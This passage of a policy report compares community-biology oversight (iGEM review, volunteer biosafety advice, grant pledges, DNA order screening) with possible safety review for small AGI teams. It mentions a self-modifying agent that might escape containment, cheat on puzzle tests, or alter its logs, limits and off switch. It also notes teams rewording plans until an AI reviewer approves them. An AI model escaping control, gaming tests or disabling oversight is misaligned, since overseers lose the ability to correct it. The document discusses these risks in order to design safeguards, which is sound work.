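One expert in eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project, and the same calculation gives a 51 percent chance that nobody on the panel would argue for stopping it. On these figures, a panel would need nine members to have a 90 percent chance of including an opponent of the insect project, and 18 for the psilocybin project. Few volunteer boards could find 18 reviewers for each difficult case. These numbers are uncertain because they rest on eight people's opinions, but the problem would remain if the true shares were somewhat different.

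The study probably overstates how much reviewers on a real board would disagree. Its reviewers worked alone and could not question the teams, and several complained that they lacked information. Greene and colleagues also left out obviously safe and obviously dangerous projects, on which experts would presumably agree more. But a board needs expert judgement mainly for borderline projects, and simple rules can handle many of the others.

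This is a good reason for any review board, including one for AI, to decide as much as possible in advance. Reviewers recommended better security in more than 80 percent of their assessments of the psilocybin project, so a board could require it for every project involving such drugs and spend its discussions on other questions. Members should write down their own judgement before they hear anyone else's, as Greene and colleagues recommend, so that a confident colleague doesn't decide the outcome early. They should also explain how they think the harm would happen, because two people who both give a project a 4 may be worried about different things, and the team may be able to fix only one of them.

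A longer form may not help much. The students rated each project before and after working through the questions about harms and benefits, and their ratings did not change on average. Teams may still provide useful facts in their answers, but organisers should not assume that filling in a form makes people more cautious.

The disagreement would also let teams look for a more lenient review. A university biologist usually has only one biosafety committee to satisfy, whereas an AI team that fails one contest's review can enter another contest the same week. Organisers would need to share their decisions, or at least ask each team whether anyone had already rejected the project.

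### Where AGI teams seek recognition

Small AGI projects have no equivalent of iGEM, but they have places to present their work. Ben Goertzel's annual AGI research conference is probably the most welcoming to independent teams. It publishes papers and includes unusual designs that might not be considered elsewhere. Speakers discuss safety, among other subjects, but the conference does not appear to require a safety test of the systems they present.

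Even a strict conference would review work only after it was done. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, has gone further than most. Authors complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. Answering "no" on the checklist does not normally lead to rejection. Authors may also have put the code and weights online months before reviewers see the paper.

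ARC Prize has more influence over what people build. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the contest in 2024 around visual puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI. About 1,450 teams competed in 2025, more than three times the number at this year's iGEM final. The prize money is substantial, and a small team can do well with a clever method and little computing power.

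The main conditions of the 2024 and 2025 contests concerned fairness and openness. Each program had to solve hidden puzzles offline on the contest's machines, so that nobody could pass the puzzles to a large company's model. This rule also happens to contain the program while it runs there, but not while it runs on the team's own computers in the months before. Winners also had to publish their code, which suits teams that believe in open development. But if organisers discovered that a winning entry was dangerous, the rules would still require its publication, and there would be no obvious procedure for delaying it.

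In 2024 the organisers enforced their condition that teams publish their solutions to win the prize. MindsAI, the team with the highest score, chose not to publish and gave up its claim to the prize, but still got public credit for the score. A safety condition would face the same problem, since it would only influence teams that wanted the prize more than they wanted to avoid the condition.

Hackathons last a day or a weekend, which leaves almost no time for review and rules out a check-in that takes three days. Their rules usually cover conduct, eligibility and who owns the result. Organisers could still set a few fixed limits, such as supplying accounts on isolated machines and barring agents from contacting strangers.

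Leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, run all year and often require no application, because their operators can test any model with public weights. A leaderboard could show safety results beside ability scores, or refuse to rank models that have no safety results. But small teams choose which scores to advertise. Nous Research promotes Hermes on a test that rewards models for refusing less, so it might treat a poor safety score for permissiveness as good publicity.

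### A review form for a self-modifying agent

Of these venues, a contest like ARC Prize could most easily borrow iGEM's procedure. Suppose it did, and a team of four entered an agent that improves itself. The team starts with an open model, gives it programming tools and lets it rewrite parts of its own software. After each change, the agent tries a set of puzzles and keeps the new version if its score goes up. Nobody on the team works for a university or a large company.

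The organisers would need a short definition of self-modification. If they copied iGEM's emphasis on function, they might write "any system that can change how it behaves in later tasks without a person approving the change". That would cover this agent, but also Hermes, which writes reusable instructions for itself, and every assistant that remembers a user's preferences. The contest would then receive hundreds of unnecessary declarations, much as iGEM received six mistaken ones. A better definition would exclude changes to notes and stored preferences, and cover changes to an agent's code, weights, permissions or the tests that decide which version is kept.

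The team's form might then come back like this:

| What the team plans to do | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Run a listed open model on public puzzles, offline | Free | The model has published safety tests |
| Let the agent edit its own notes and instructions | Free | The team keeps every version and can undo the change |
| Let the agent rewrite its own code | Needs approval | It runs on an isolated machine, with a limit on time and computing |
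| Train the model further on the agent's successful attempts | Needs approval | The team repeats the safety tests after each round of training |
| Let the agent read websites | Needs approval | It can reach only the sites on an agreed list |
| Test the agent with volunteers | Needs approval | The volunteers know what they are dealing with and can stop |
| Publish the final code and weights | Needs approval | Reviewers see the test results first and answer by a fixed date |
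| Let the agent alter its logs, its limits or its off switch | Barred | The team could lose the means to notice or correct a problem |
| Let the agent copy itself to machines outside the team's control | Barred | Nobody could be sure of recalling the copies |
| Let the agent act on strangers' accounts or systems | Barred | Those people have not agreed to take part |

The last three bans correspond to iGEM's bans on release and human testing and, like them, apply no matter how good the team's reasons are. The team could start on the first two rows immediately while waiting for an answer about the rest.

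Two reviewers might well disagree about the third row. One could regard code rewriting on an isolated machine as routine programming, while another could worry that the agent will escape or learn to cheat on the puzzles. The form should therefore ask for details that would change the answer, such as how the machine is isolated, what the agent can edit, and who is watching while it runs. An overall risk rating from 1 to 5 would depend mostly on who reviewed the project.

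At the second deadline, the team would submit a record of the agent's changes, the latest safety tests, and any time the agent had reached a site or file it should not have. A large jump in ability should also require a new check-in, even if the next deadline is two months away.

The burden on the team would be tolerable. Completing the form might take an evening, and the team would need logs and tests anyway to know whether its agent was improving. The reviewers would have more work. If a tenth of 1,450 teams needed approval, and three reviewers spent two hours on each request, the contest would need about 870 hours of expert time, or roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. The contest could reduce those hours by reviewing only the leading teams, but then it would review most projects after the risky work was over, or not at all.

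Open teams would probably object most to the delay before publication, so a team should be free to publish if the reviewers missed their deadline. Reviewers would also need the power to extend the delay if tests found something serious, and the rules would have to define "serious" before anyone entered. Otherwise a team could reasonably suspect the organisers of holding back a rival.

### Supervisors, calendars and prizes

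iGEM's form has some authority behind it because a university scientist usually signs it. The supervisor sees the laboratory during the summer and will still have a job and a reputation to protect after the students have left. iGEM can also complain to the university. Four independent programmers may have no employer who cares what they do with their evenings. A contest could ask an outside engineer to vouch for them, much as Open Insulin asked existing members to vouch for new ones, but a friend who signs a form in April is a weak substitute for someone who is in the building in July.

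The competition's calendar is easier to copy. iGEM knows roughly when students will choose a project, start experiments and present their results, so it can ask questions at useful moments. Conferences and ARC Prize also have deadlines, but mainly use them to collect finished work. ARC Prize could add a check-in at registration without changing much else. But leaderboards have no annual schedule, and a team building a product will not pause for three months to wait for a contest's reviewers.

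iGEM's prize incentives would not be easy to copy in AI contests. Any iGEM team that meets the criteria can earn a medal, so nearly every team has something to lose if it breaks the rules. ARC Prize gives most of its money to a handful of winners, so a team in 600th place has no realistic chance of a prize, although its agent might still be dangerous. To influence such teams, a contest would have to offer something many of them could get, such as free computing or a safety badge that investors and users recognised. IDT offers each iGEM team $3,800 worth of DNA. The same amount would rent a powerful chip for 1,900 hours, or about 11 weeks, at $2 an hour.

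A generous prize could also lead people to work on self-modifying agents when they would otherwise have worked on something else. Millett and colleagues raise a similar concern that training more experts to review gene drive work might lead to more of it. An AI contest could reduce this risk by scoring teams on how reliably they can limit and reverse an agent's changes to itself, and giving no extra credit for how much it changes.

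Even a well-designed contest would miss teams that can become known in other ways. Few community laboratories have ever entered iGEM, and small AGI projects have even less reason to seek a judge's approval. OpenBGI is looking for investors and business partners, and Nous already has millions of downloads. A medal would help new, unknown teams most, which are also the hardest to find through surveys.

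## Volunteer safety advice and conditions on grants

People who work alone and never enter a competition may still need safety advice and money, and community biology tried to use both to reach them. DIYbio.org opened a free advice service in 2013, and in 2020 an online platform required a safety pledge from anyone who applied for its small grants.

### Ask a Biosafety Expert

Bobe announced the service on the DIYbio mailing list in January 2013 (*Ask a Biosafety Expert*). He had three experts and did not know how many questions would arrive. Anyone could submit a question online, anonymously if they wished. According to the service's own description, *How It Works*, a few members of a volunteer committee answered "select questions" and published the answers.

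The volunteers were professionals, and DIYbio.org's later history, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, lists university biosafety officers who inspected laboratories and advised on human, animal and plant pathogens. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the service.

The first published answer concerned a project at BioCurious, where members had built a printer that deposits living cells and wanted to print mammalian tissue. The laboratory refused because mammalian cells can carry human pathogens and would have needed level 2 precautions. The group then suggested amphibian or reptile cells, but nobody at BioCurious felt able to judge the risk. Eleven days after the launch, a biosafety officer replied that this work would be safe at level 1. The officer warned that members could catch skin infections if they took the cells from live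 animals themselves, and told them to wear gloves and disinfect the printer with diluted bleach for ten minutes. A beginner could not have learned this from the code's instruction to "adopt safe practices".

Later answers came more slowly. Bobe spent much of the first six months on administration, and by July 2013 there was a backlog. He recruited more volunteers at the biosafety profession's annual conference, bringing the total to 14. In March 2014 he reported six answers in a few weeks, which is a respectable rate for unpaid people with full-time jobs but would not suit someone who wanted to start an experiment within days.

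The experts also couldn't see the laboratories they were advising. A university safety officer can inspect a lab in person, whereas these volunteers often had only a paragraph from a stranger. Bobe wanted people to send photographs and videos, but some users wanted to reveal less. In Bobe (2014), *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs*, a member of the mailing list warned that the service was "potentially setting people up for a visit from the authorities" because it was not truly anonymous. Bobe replied that he was working "on a shoestring" and did not want to promise more secrecy than he could provide.

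The service was still running in March 2016, when Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* recommended it to community laboratories. According to Mehlman and colleagues, it later closed because of the cost of liability insurance. The *Ask a Biosafety Expert* closure notice does not mention insurance, but invites foundations interested in supporting a similar programme to get in touch. The service already had a *disclaimer* rejecting liability for damages of any kind, but this offers limited protection, because an injured neighbour who never agreed to it can still sue, and even a successful defence costs money.

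### Just One Giant Lab

In February 2020 an online platform called Just One Giant Lab opened a section for amateur COVID-19 projects. Three experienced community biologists had founded the platform the year before. Anyone could join or start a project, and people proposed one-hour tests, face shields made from recycled plastic, and an app to recognise a COVID cough. About 600 people were active at the peak in late March. Some early suggestions were alarming, such as going out to collect samples, which could have brought the virus into people's own laboratories.

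Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, studied how the platform responded. They searched its public messages from March to August 2020 for words related to biosafety and analysed about 1,300 pages. The next year they interviewed 31 people: 13 who had worked on biosafety, 12 project members and six platform leaders. They did not see private messages, and some interviewees may have forgotten details by then.

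Thomas Landrain, the platform's chief executive, proposed a biosafety board on 11 March. By early April the board had ten members and had published fifteen pages of guidance on how to assess biological risks and collect samples. In the guidance, the board also told projects not to test anything on people or animals without prior approval, and not to offer tests to the public.

The board could work this fast because most of its members already knew one another from earlier safety work, much of it funded by foundations. The board also borrowed heavily from a draft of the Biosafety Handbook, and a former president of the main association of biosafety professionals joined it. A community without those ten years of preparation would probably have needed much longer.

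### Why the board only gave advice

Landrain had wanted the board to review projects as well as answer questions. One of the platform's leaders argued that a project that ignored the board's warnings about danger should have to leave. Most board members disagreed, for several reasons:

- They doubted that people who believed in open science would accept compulsory review, and feared that it would drive them away.
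- Some thought the board had no legitimate authority over strangers' projects.
- Binding review would have needed rules for approvals, violations and appeals, and nobody had written any.
- A formal approval might have made board members liable if the project later hurt someone, which would have put off the outside professionals they hoped to recruit.

One biosafety professional also saw little need for a veto. In an entire career, they had told a researcher "no" only four or five times, because there was almost always a safer way to do the work. This is a good argument for starting with advice, but it may not apply as well outside a university. University researchers know that the safety officer could refuse, and that may be why so few cases end in refusal.

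The board became advisory, and the platform's leaders kept the power to exclude people. Their code of conduct covered harassment, violence and trolling, but not unsafe experiments.

The hardest case for this arrangement came in late 2020, when RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making a COVID-19 vaccine and taking it yourself, considered joining. The board had been inactive for months, so nobody carried out a formal review. Instead, the platform's leaders and two board members held an informal video call with the group. One interviewee said the platform had declined to work with RaDVaC but had not expelled it, while another said the platform had "shut down" the group. RaDVaC's members then stopped posting there.

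Wexler and colleagues suggest that the guidance gave the leaders a standard to cite, and two interviewees agreed. The leaders may also have kept their distance without it. Either way, the refusal did more to protect the platform's reputation than to protect people from the vaccine, since the instructions were already public and RaDVaC did not need the platform to distribute them.

### What the grant pledge achieved

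The platform also received money from the AXA Research Fund, an insurer's research charity, and gave projects grants of several thousand dollars. Applicants had to tick a box confirming that they had read the biosafety guidance and would follow it.

Board members thought hardly anyone knew about their guidance, and one person struggled to find it online. But nine of the 12 project members in the study did know about it. Eight of those nine had received a grant, and the three who did not know about it had received none. If knowledge of the guidance had nothing to do with grants, the chance that all three uninformed people would be among the four without a grant is

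C(4,3) / C(12,3) = 4/220 ≈ 1.8%

So the pattern is probably not a coincidence, even in such a small group, but it doesn't prove that the tick-box caused the difference. People who applied for money may have been more involved in the platform and more likely to come across the guidance in other ways.

None of the 12 mentioned using the guidance. Some of their projects involved only software or teaching, and most projects on the platform never reached a stage where biosafety mattered. The few that did tended to have experienced leaders who, in the board's view, were already working safely. The pledge therefore seems to have been an easy way to make people aware of a rule, but we can't tell from the study whether it would have changed a dangerous experiment. People could also tick the box without describing their plans, so a reviewer would have had nothing to check.

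It does show that people will accept conditions from a funder that they might reject from a regulator. Wexler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which community biologists were "especially opposed to mandatory, rule-based oversight mechanisms", yet the grant applicants ticked the box.

### A review board with insurance to offer

Mehlman and colleagues propose replacing Ask a Biosafety Expert with a community review board. An experimenter would submit a plan voluntarily and could ask for confidentiality. Volunteer experts, whom the community might elect, would review it, perhaps for a small fee. Mehlman and colleagues prefer this to asking for comments on a blog, because the quality of the advice there would depend on who replied, and secretive experimenters would be unlikely to post.

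As early as 2013, Jessica Richman and Zachary Apte suggested a "mini-IRB", a cheap and quick version of the institutional review boards that approve American research on people. Privately funded projects outside universities often need no such approval, as Resnik explained in *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* (2019), but those who want a review anyway may struggle to get one. *Empowering grassroots innovation to accelerate biomedical research* (2021) reports that existing boards rarely recognise projects without an institution. According to *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024), boards are reluctant partly because many at universities can barely keep up with their own researchers and worry about liability for outside projects.

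Mehlman and colleagues suggest that people might submit plans voluntarily if doing so gave them access to liability insurance through the board. The National Association of Rocketry already offers such insurance to amateur rocket builders, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics and the American home brewers' association have similar schemes. Mehlman and colleagues also hope that courts would presume that someone who followed the board's advice had behaved reasonably. An injured person could overturn this presumption by showing that the experimenter had departed from the approved plan, and it would not protect anybody who caused harm intentionally or recklessly.

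This is a better incentive than a certificate, but the board would have to buy insurance for its own reviewers as well as arrange it for experimenters. Ask a Biosafety Expert could not afford even the cheaper of the two. Amateur gene editing would also be harder to insure than model rocketry, because insurers have few past claims to base a price on, while they can estimate the damage from a stray rocket using years of similar accidents.

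Insurance also appeals mainly to those with something to lose, such as a laboratory with a lease and a bank account. A student with no savings is not worth suing and may decide not to buy it. Someone who plans to inject only themselves is even less likely to be interested.

The same division would probably appear among small AGI projects. OpenBGI plans joint ventures in medicine and robotics, and a hospital that buys a system from it may well insist on insurance. The insurer could ask for safety tests before setting a price. An anonymous programmer who posts an agent on GitHub has no customer to insist on insurance.

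### Free advice for small AI teams

Large AI companies can get outside experts to examine a model before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes one such examination in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave it access on 26 October 2026 and received preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The final report arrived on 13 November, four days before the public release.

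A small team can get some of this help for free. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, software for running safety tests on models, and members of online research groups such as EleutherAI answer technical questions from strangers. A company that hosts models may also give informal advice, as Hugging Face did when Yannic Kilcher consulted it about GPT-4chan. None of these quite matches Ask a Biosafety Expert, where someone with relevant training agreed to consider a stranger's particular plan.

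Standard tests are cheap to run. Renting four chips at $2 an hour each costs about $190 a day, which is enough to put many questions to a model the size of Covenant-72B. Expert attention costs far more. Two specialists who each spent a week on a model at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, nearly as much as the $9,000 of computing needed to turn the raw Covenant model into a chat assistant. A three-person team is unlikely to double its budget for advice the law doesn't require, so a donor would have to pay for it or volunteers would have to provide it.

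Remote advice could work better for AI than it did for biology. A biosafety officer advising by email could not inspect a garage lab, but an AI team can send an adviser its code, logs and even the model. The adviser can then run the model and try to make it misbehave. The adviser would still lack some context, such as which accounts an agent can use and whether anyone monitors it overnight, so a useful enquiry form would start with questions about these.

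Publishing every answer, as Ask a Biosafety Expert did, would be riskier for an AI service. Advice on disinfecting a printer helps everyone who reads it, but criminals could learn which model to download from an answer confirming that it can break into company networks. The service could publish general lessons and keep the details private until the team had dealt with the problem. Privacy might also reassure teams that fear a visit from the authorities, if the service told them in advance what it would feel obliged to report.

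Liability would come up again once the advice concerned a real release. Advisers run little risk when they answer general questions, but a team that published a model after consulting them could tell an injured customer that the experts had approved it. Anyone founding such a service should find out what insurance costs before recruiting the experts.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could read every plan within minutes for a few cents, and using one would avoid the problem of volunteers resigning from the committee, but it is less clear whether the model's judgement is good enough.

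The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Baig and colleagues had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and the models being tested had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers had preferred.

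The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for guessing. Fable 5 got about 55 pairs right, and guessing would get 46. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

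Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* measures whether a model can tell which safety research is more worth doing, not whether it can recognise a dangerous project. A model with poor taste in research might still notice that a self-modifying agent has unrestricted internet access, or it might miss a danger that any experienced engineer would see. Low scores are a reason for caution about a model's judgement in general, but a review board would need a test, built from hazardous and harmless plans, of whether a model can tell them apart. That test would be difficult to mark because experts disagree about the borderline cases.

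The conditions may also have been unfair to both sides. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A real reviewer would have more time. The commenter also objected that the model could not search the web. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), another recent test of practical judgement, tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

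The wording of the request can also matter a lot. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught 5.4 percent of the unsound proposals and rejected none of the sound ones. An "aggressive" prompt raised the share caught to 55.6 percent, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

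*SoundnessBench* is also about quality rather than danger, but safety committees face a similar trade-off. Suppose a model reviewed plans for hazards with the same error rates, and ten in every hundred plans were hazardous. Of those hundred, it would flag about 29, only five or six of them hazardous, and would miss the other four or five hazardous plans. Human reviewers would have fewer plans to read, but they could not safely ignore the roughly 71 that the model had passed.

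A team could also keep rewording its plan until the model approved it, or choose a model trained to refuse less. The board, not the team, should therefore choose the model and the prompt, and should keep a record of every attempt. Within those limits, a model could spot missing answers, ask follow-up questions and run standard tests, leaving the experts more time for hard cases. *TASTE* also gives some reason for confidence in expert review. Agreement among its experts rose from 53 to 68 percent once they had discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements.

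### The Sentient Foundation's $42 million

Funders can ask for more than advisers can, and at least one funder is targeting small AGI projects. The Sentient Foundation (2026) launched in February as a non-profit to keep AGI open-source and "aligned with humanity". In June it announced $42 million for people building AGI in the open (The Next Web, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, 2026). Some of the money will be grants, which take no share of a team's company, and some will be investments in start-ups.

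The programme could reach a large part of the field. If it gave out all its money in grants of $100,000, it would fund 420 teams, nearly six times the number of AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020. Applicants need the money and many will share the foundation's beliefs, so they would be much less suspicious of a request from the foundation than of the same request from OpenAI.

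The condition that The Next Web describes requires at least one critical element of a project to remain openly available and to contribute to adoption, innovation or the growth of open-source AI. An advisory council from the open-source community will help set funding priorities. The article mentions no safety condition, although the Sentient Foundation lists championing "alignment and safety standards" among its activities.

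The openness rule requires a team to keep one critical element open, so it could publish its code or its tests and withhold the weights until somebody has examined them. The foundation could therefore add a safety condition without giving up its founding principle.

### What other funders require

Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* shows how much a funder can demand. Wellcome is a British charity that pays for health research, and its policy covers AI and other computing work that could create biological risks. Researchers must describe the risks in their application, consider less dangerous methods and assess the project before they start. They must also get independent expert advice and, during the work, tell Wellcome about accidents, near misses and significant changes in risk.

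Their organisations must also have someone responsible for biological risk throughout the project and align with a list of international agreements and standards. A team of three could not easily do this, though Wellcome says it takes local context and capacity into account. Wellcome also pays for safety training, travel to that training, and dedicated safety staff where an institution has none. By contrast, the platform's COVID-19 grants came with a pledge but very little help in keeping it.

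AI companies already judge some grant applicants on safety. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth and Wellbeing Grant*, which took applications in early 2026, gave high weight to ethical design, protection of minors and safe data handling. Applicants proposed work on young people's wellbeing, not AGI, but the scheme shows that a technology funder can score safeguards alongside feasibility without a separate bureaucracy.

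Gifts of computing usually come with lighter conditions. The large cloud companies give credits to start-ups, and Google has offered AI start-ups as much as $350,000. Applicants typically have to describe their company's age, investors and product, and accept general rules against illegal or abusive use. At $2 a chip-hour, $350,000 would buy about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the threshold at which the European guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, though cloud companies often charge more than that, so the credits may buy less. A provider that already reads applications for these credits could also ask what the model will be able to do and who will test it.

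### Designing a safety condition

A funder can easily add a pledge to a grant, but it has more influence if it pays in instalments. Suppose a foundation gives a four-person team $100,000 to build an agent. It could pay $50,000 once the team has written a short plan describing the agent's permissions and the worst plausible accident, and another $30,000 when the team reports midway on tests and incidents. The foundation would hold the last $20,000 until it had seen the results of agreed safety tests, and the team would not publish the agent's weights before then.

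The foundation should pay for the tests on top of the grant. At $5,000 a team, testing 420 teams would cost $2.1 million, or 5 percent of a budget the size of Sentient's. For each team, the $5,000 would cover standard tests and a few days of an expert's time, but not an examination like SecureBio's, so the foundation would have to save longer reviews for the most capable systems.

The condition should also cover the whole project. Otherwise a team could spend the grant on a harmless website and pay for the risky training from another account. NIH's Guidelines already close this loophole at the institutions it funds. A foundation could ask for a similar commitment for one year, though a team with several funders would want them to agree on one set of tests.

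Even this would work only while the team needed the money. The final $20,000 might matter a lot to four people paying their own rent, but very little to a company like Nous Research after it had raised $90 million. A foundation that invests in a start-up can write safety duties into the investment agreement, which can last longer than a grant. It would need to do so early, before other investors compete to offer easier terms.

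Teams can also raise money from the public. In late 2015 Jo Zayner began an Indiegogo crowdfunding campaign to produce CRISPR kits. By the following March it had raised more than $62,000, over six times its goal, according to a Scientific American article. The campaign video showed Petri dishes stored beside food in a refrigerator. The article called for codes of conduct for both crowdfunding platforms and conventional funders. A platform could ask for a safety plan before opening a campaign, but it usually earns a share of the money raised, and backers may never think to ask for a plan.

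## Screening by DNA suppliers and its counterparts in computing

A project that raises its own money can ignore funders, but it still depends on suppliers. Few biologists make long stretches of DNA themselves. Someone who needs a custom gene usually sends the sequence to a company. In supplier screening, the company checks the order and who the customer is before supplying the DNA, and it can refuse the sale. This screening applies whether or not the customer has signed a code of ethics.

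### What happens to an order

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) names Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999, as one of the first to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the company agreed to try Blackwatch, a program that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous agents on the federal list. Blackwatch did not send sequences to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential.

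Today's procedure follows the same outline but is more thorough. Software compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and with a general library such as GenBank, NIH's public collection of DNA sequences. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those. Under American guidance from 2010, the test was whether any stretch of the order resembled a listed organism more closely than it resembled anything else. This "best match" rule avoids many false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many of their genes with harmless relatives.

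When an order produces a match, a human expert reviews it and accepts it, rejects it or asks for a closer check on the customer.

The company also checks customers who order something harmless. It asks for their institution, shipping address, phone number and email address, and compares their names with government lists. Anyone who wants part of a regulated pathogen must explain what it is for, and the company verifies that person independently. The industry's current protocol advises reviewers to consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent. If the reviewers still have doubts, the company can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

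Expert review is the expensive part of screening. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and they dropped the idea within a few months. The problem has since become worse, because the price of DNA has kept falling while the cost of experts has not. Free software such as SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, helps. It compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so the customer's design stays secret and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

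### The industry's consortium

DNA companies had selfish reasons to start screening. A 2004 American law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and defined the virus so broadly that manufacturers feared breaking the law by accident. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a small fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything terrible happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

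Its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has lasted. Five companies announced it in November 2009 and agreed to apply a common screening protocol. They put their combined share of the world's capacity at about 80 percent, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). Members keep screening records for at least eight years. Since a 2017 revision, they have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine research laboratories. The latest version of the protocol, from September 2024, also restricts sales of such DNA through resellers. Members now include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI.

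The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also estimates the members' market share at 80 percent, and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This inference is rough, because market share measures sales rather than the number of orders, and some companies outside the consortium may screen too.

No law made the companies do this. In *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) argue that screening is in the companies' own interest because the industry depends on public acceptance. They compare it to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because researchers found that joining the programme did not reduce a company's pollution.

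DNA screening is easier to check than a promise to pollute less, because an outsider can test a supplier. Such tests have found weaknesses, and a team of iGEM students who ran one shared the results with the industry. A company must show that it can screen before it joins the consortium, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says that members don't have to be tested again.

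Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It also wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by then. That is harder than covering 80 percent of the market, because a few large companies can account for most sales.

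### What screening costs amateurs

According to Mehlman and colleagues, members of the consortium and some other suppliers have agreed to ship only to "valid business locations", not to home addresses or post office boxes. This excludes people who work in a garage, whatever they plan to make. Amateurs report that suppliers do not check addresses thoroughly, so the rule may exclude those who give a home address honestly while letting through those who lie.

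Some companies deliberately serve home users. In January 2022, someone planning a laboratory asked the DIYbio mailing list about home deliveries. In the thread, Pochekailov (2022), *Any problem ordering supplies to a residential address?*, the equipment company Bento Bio replied that it shipped to homes and had been founded to support amateur biology. Its products are for copying and examining DNA, but it does not make genes to order.

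Joining a community laboratory is another way round the problem, because it has premises where a supplier can deliver. The laboratory can therefore also withhold deliveries from members who ignore its rules. The 2010 guidance suggested that suppliers could ask customers without an institution for references. The government rejected a proposal to let refused customers appeal, saying that companies already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons.

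Screening also misses amateurs who never order custom DNA. In the 2013 survey, far fewer respondents had synthesised a gene than had added one to bacteria. Someone who buys a standard kit does not choose the sequence, so there is little for a supplier to examine. But a safety reviewer would most want to meet the people who design new sequences, and screening reaches far more of them than iGEM or a volunteer advice service does.

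### The rules in late 2026

American screening was voluntary for everyone until the White House published a framework in 2024. It required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that stated they were screening. The requirement was due to start in April 2025. In an executive order on 5 May 2025, President Trump called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement.

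The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system, which will be in full force in October 2027:

- Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and verify their customers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the definition of a dangerous sequence and test suppliers, who until now have vouched for themselves.
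- A benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. There is a limited exception for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do all this work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many synthesisers already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

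The new policy does not apply to a community laboratory that takes no federal money, or to private companies. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do.

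That competition helps explain why major synthesis companies want a law for the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 (S. 3741), and the House has its own (H.R. 10197). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and cover every supplier, reseller and synthesiser manufacturer. Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote in November, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

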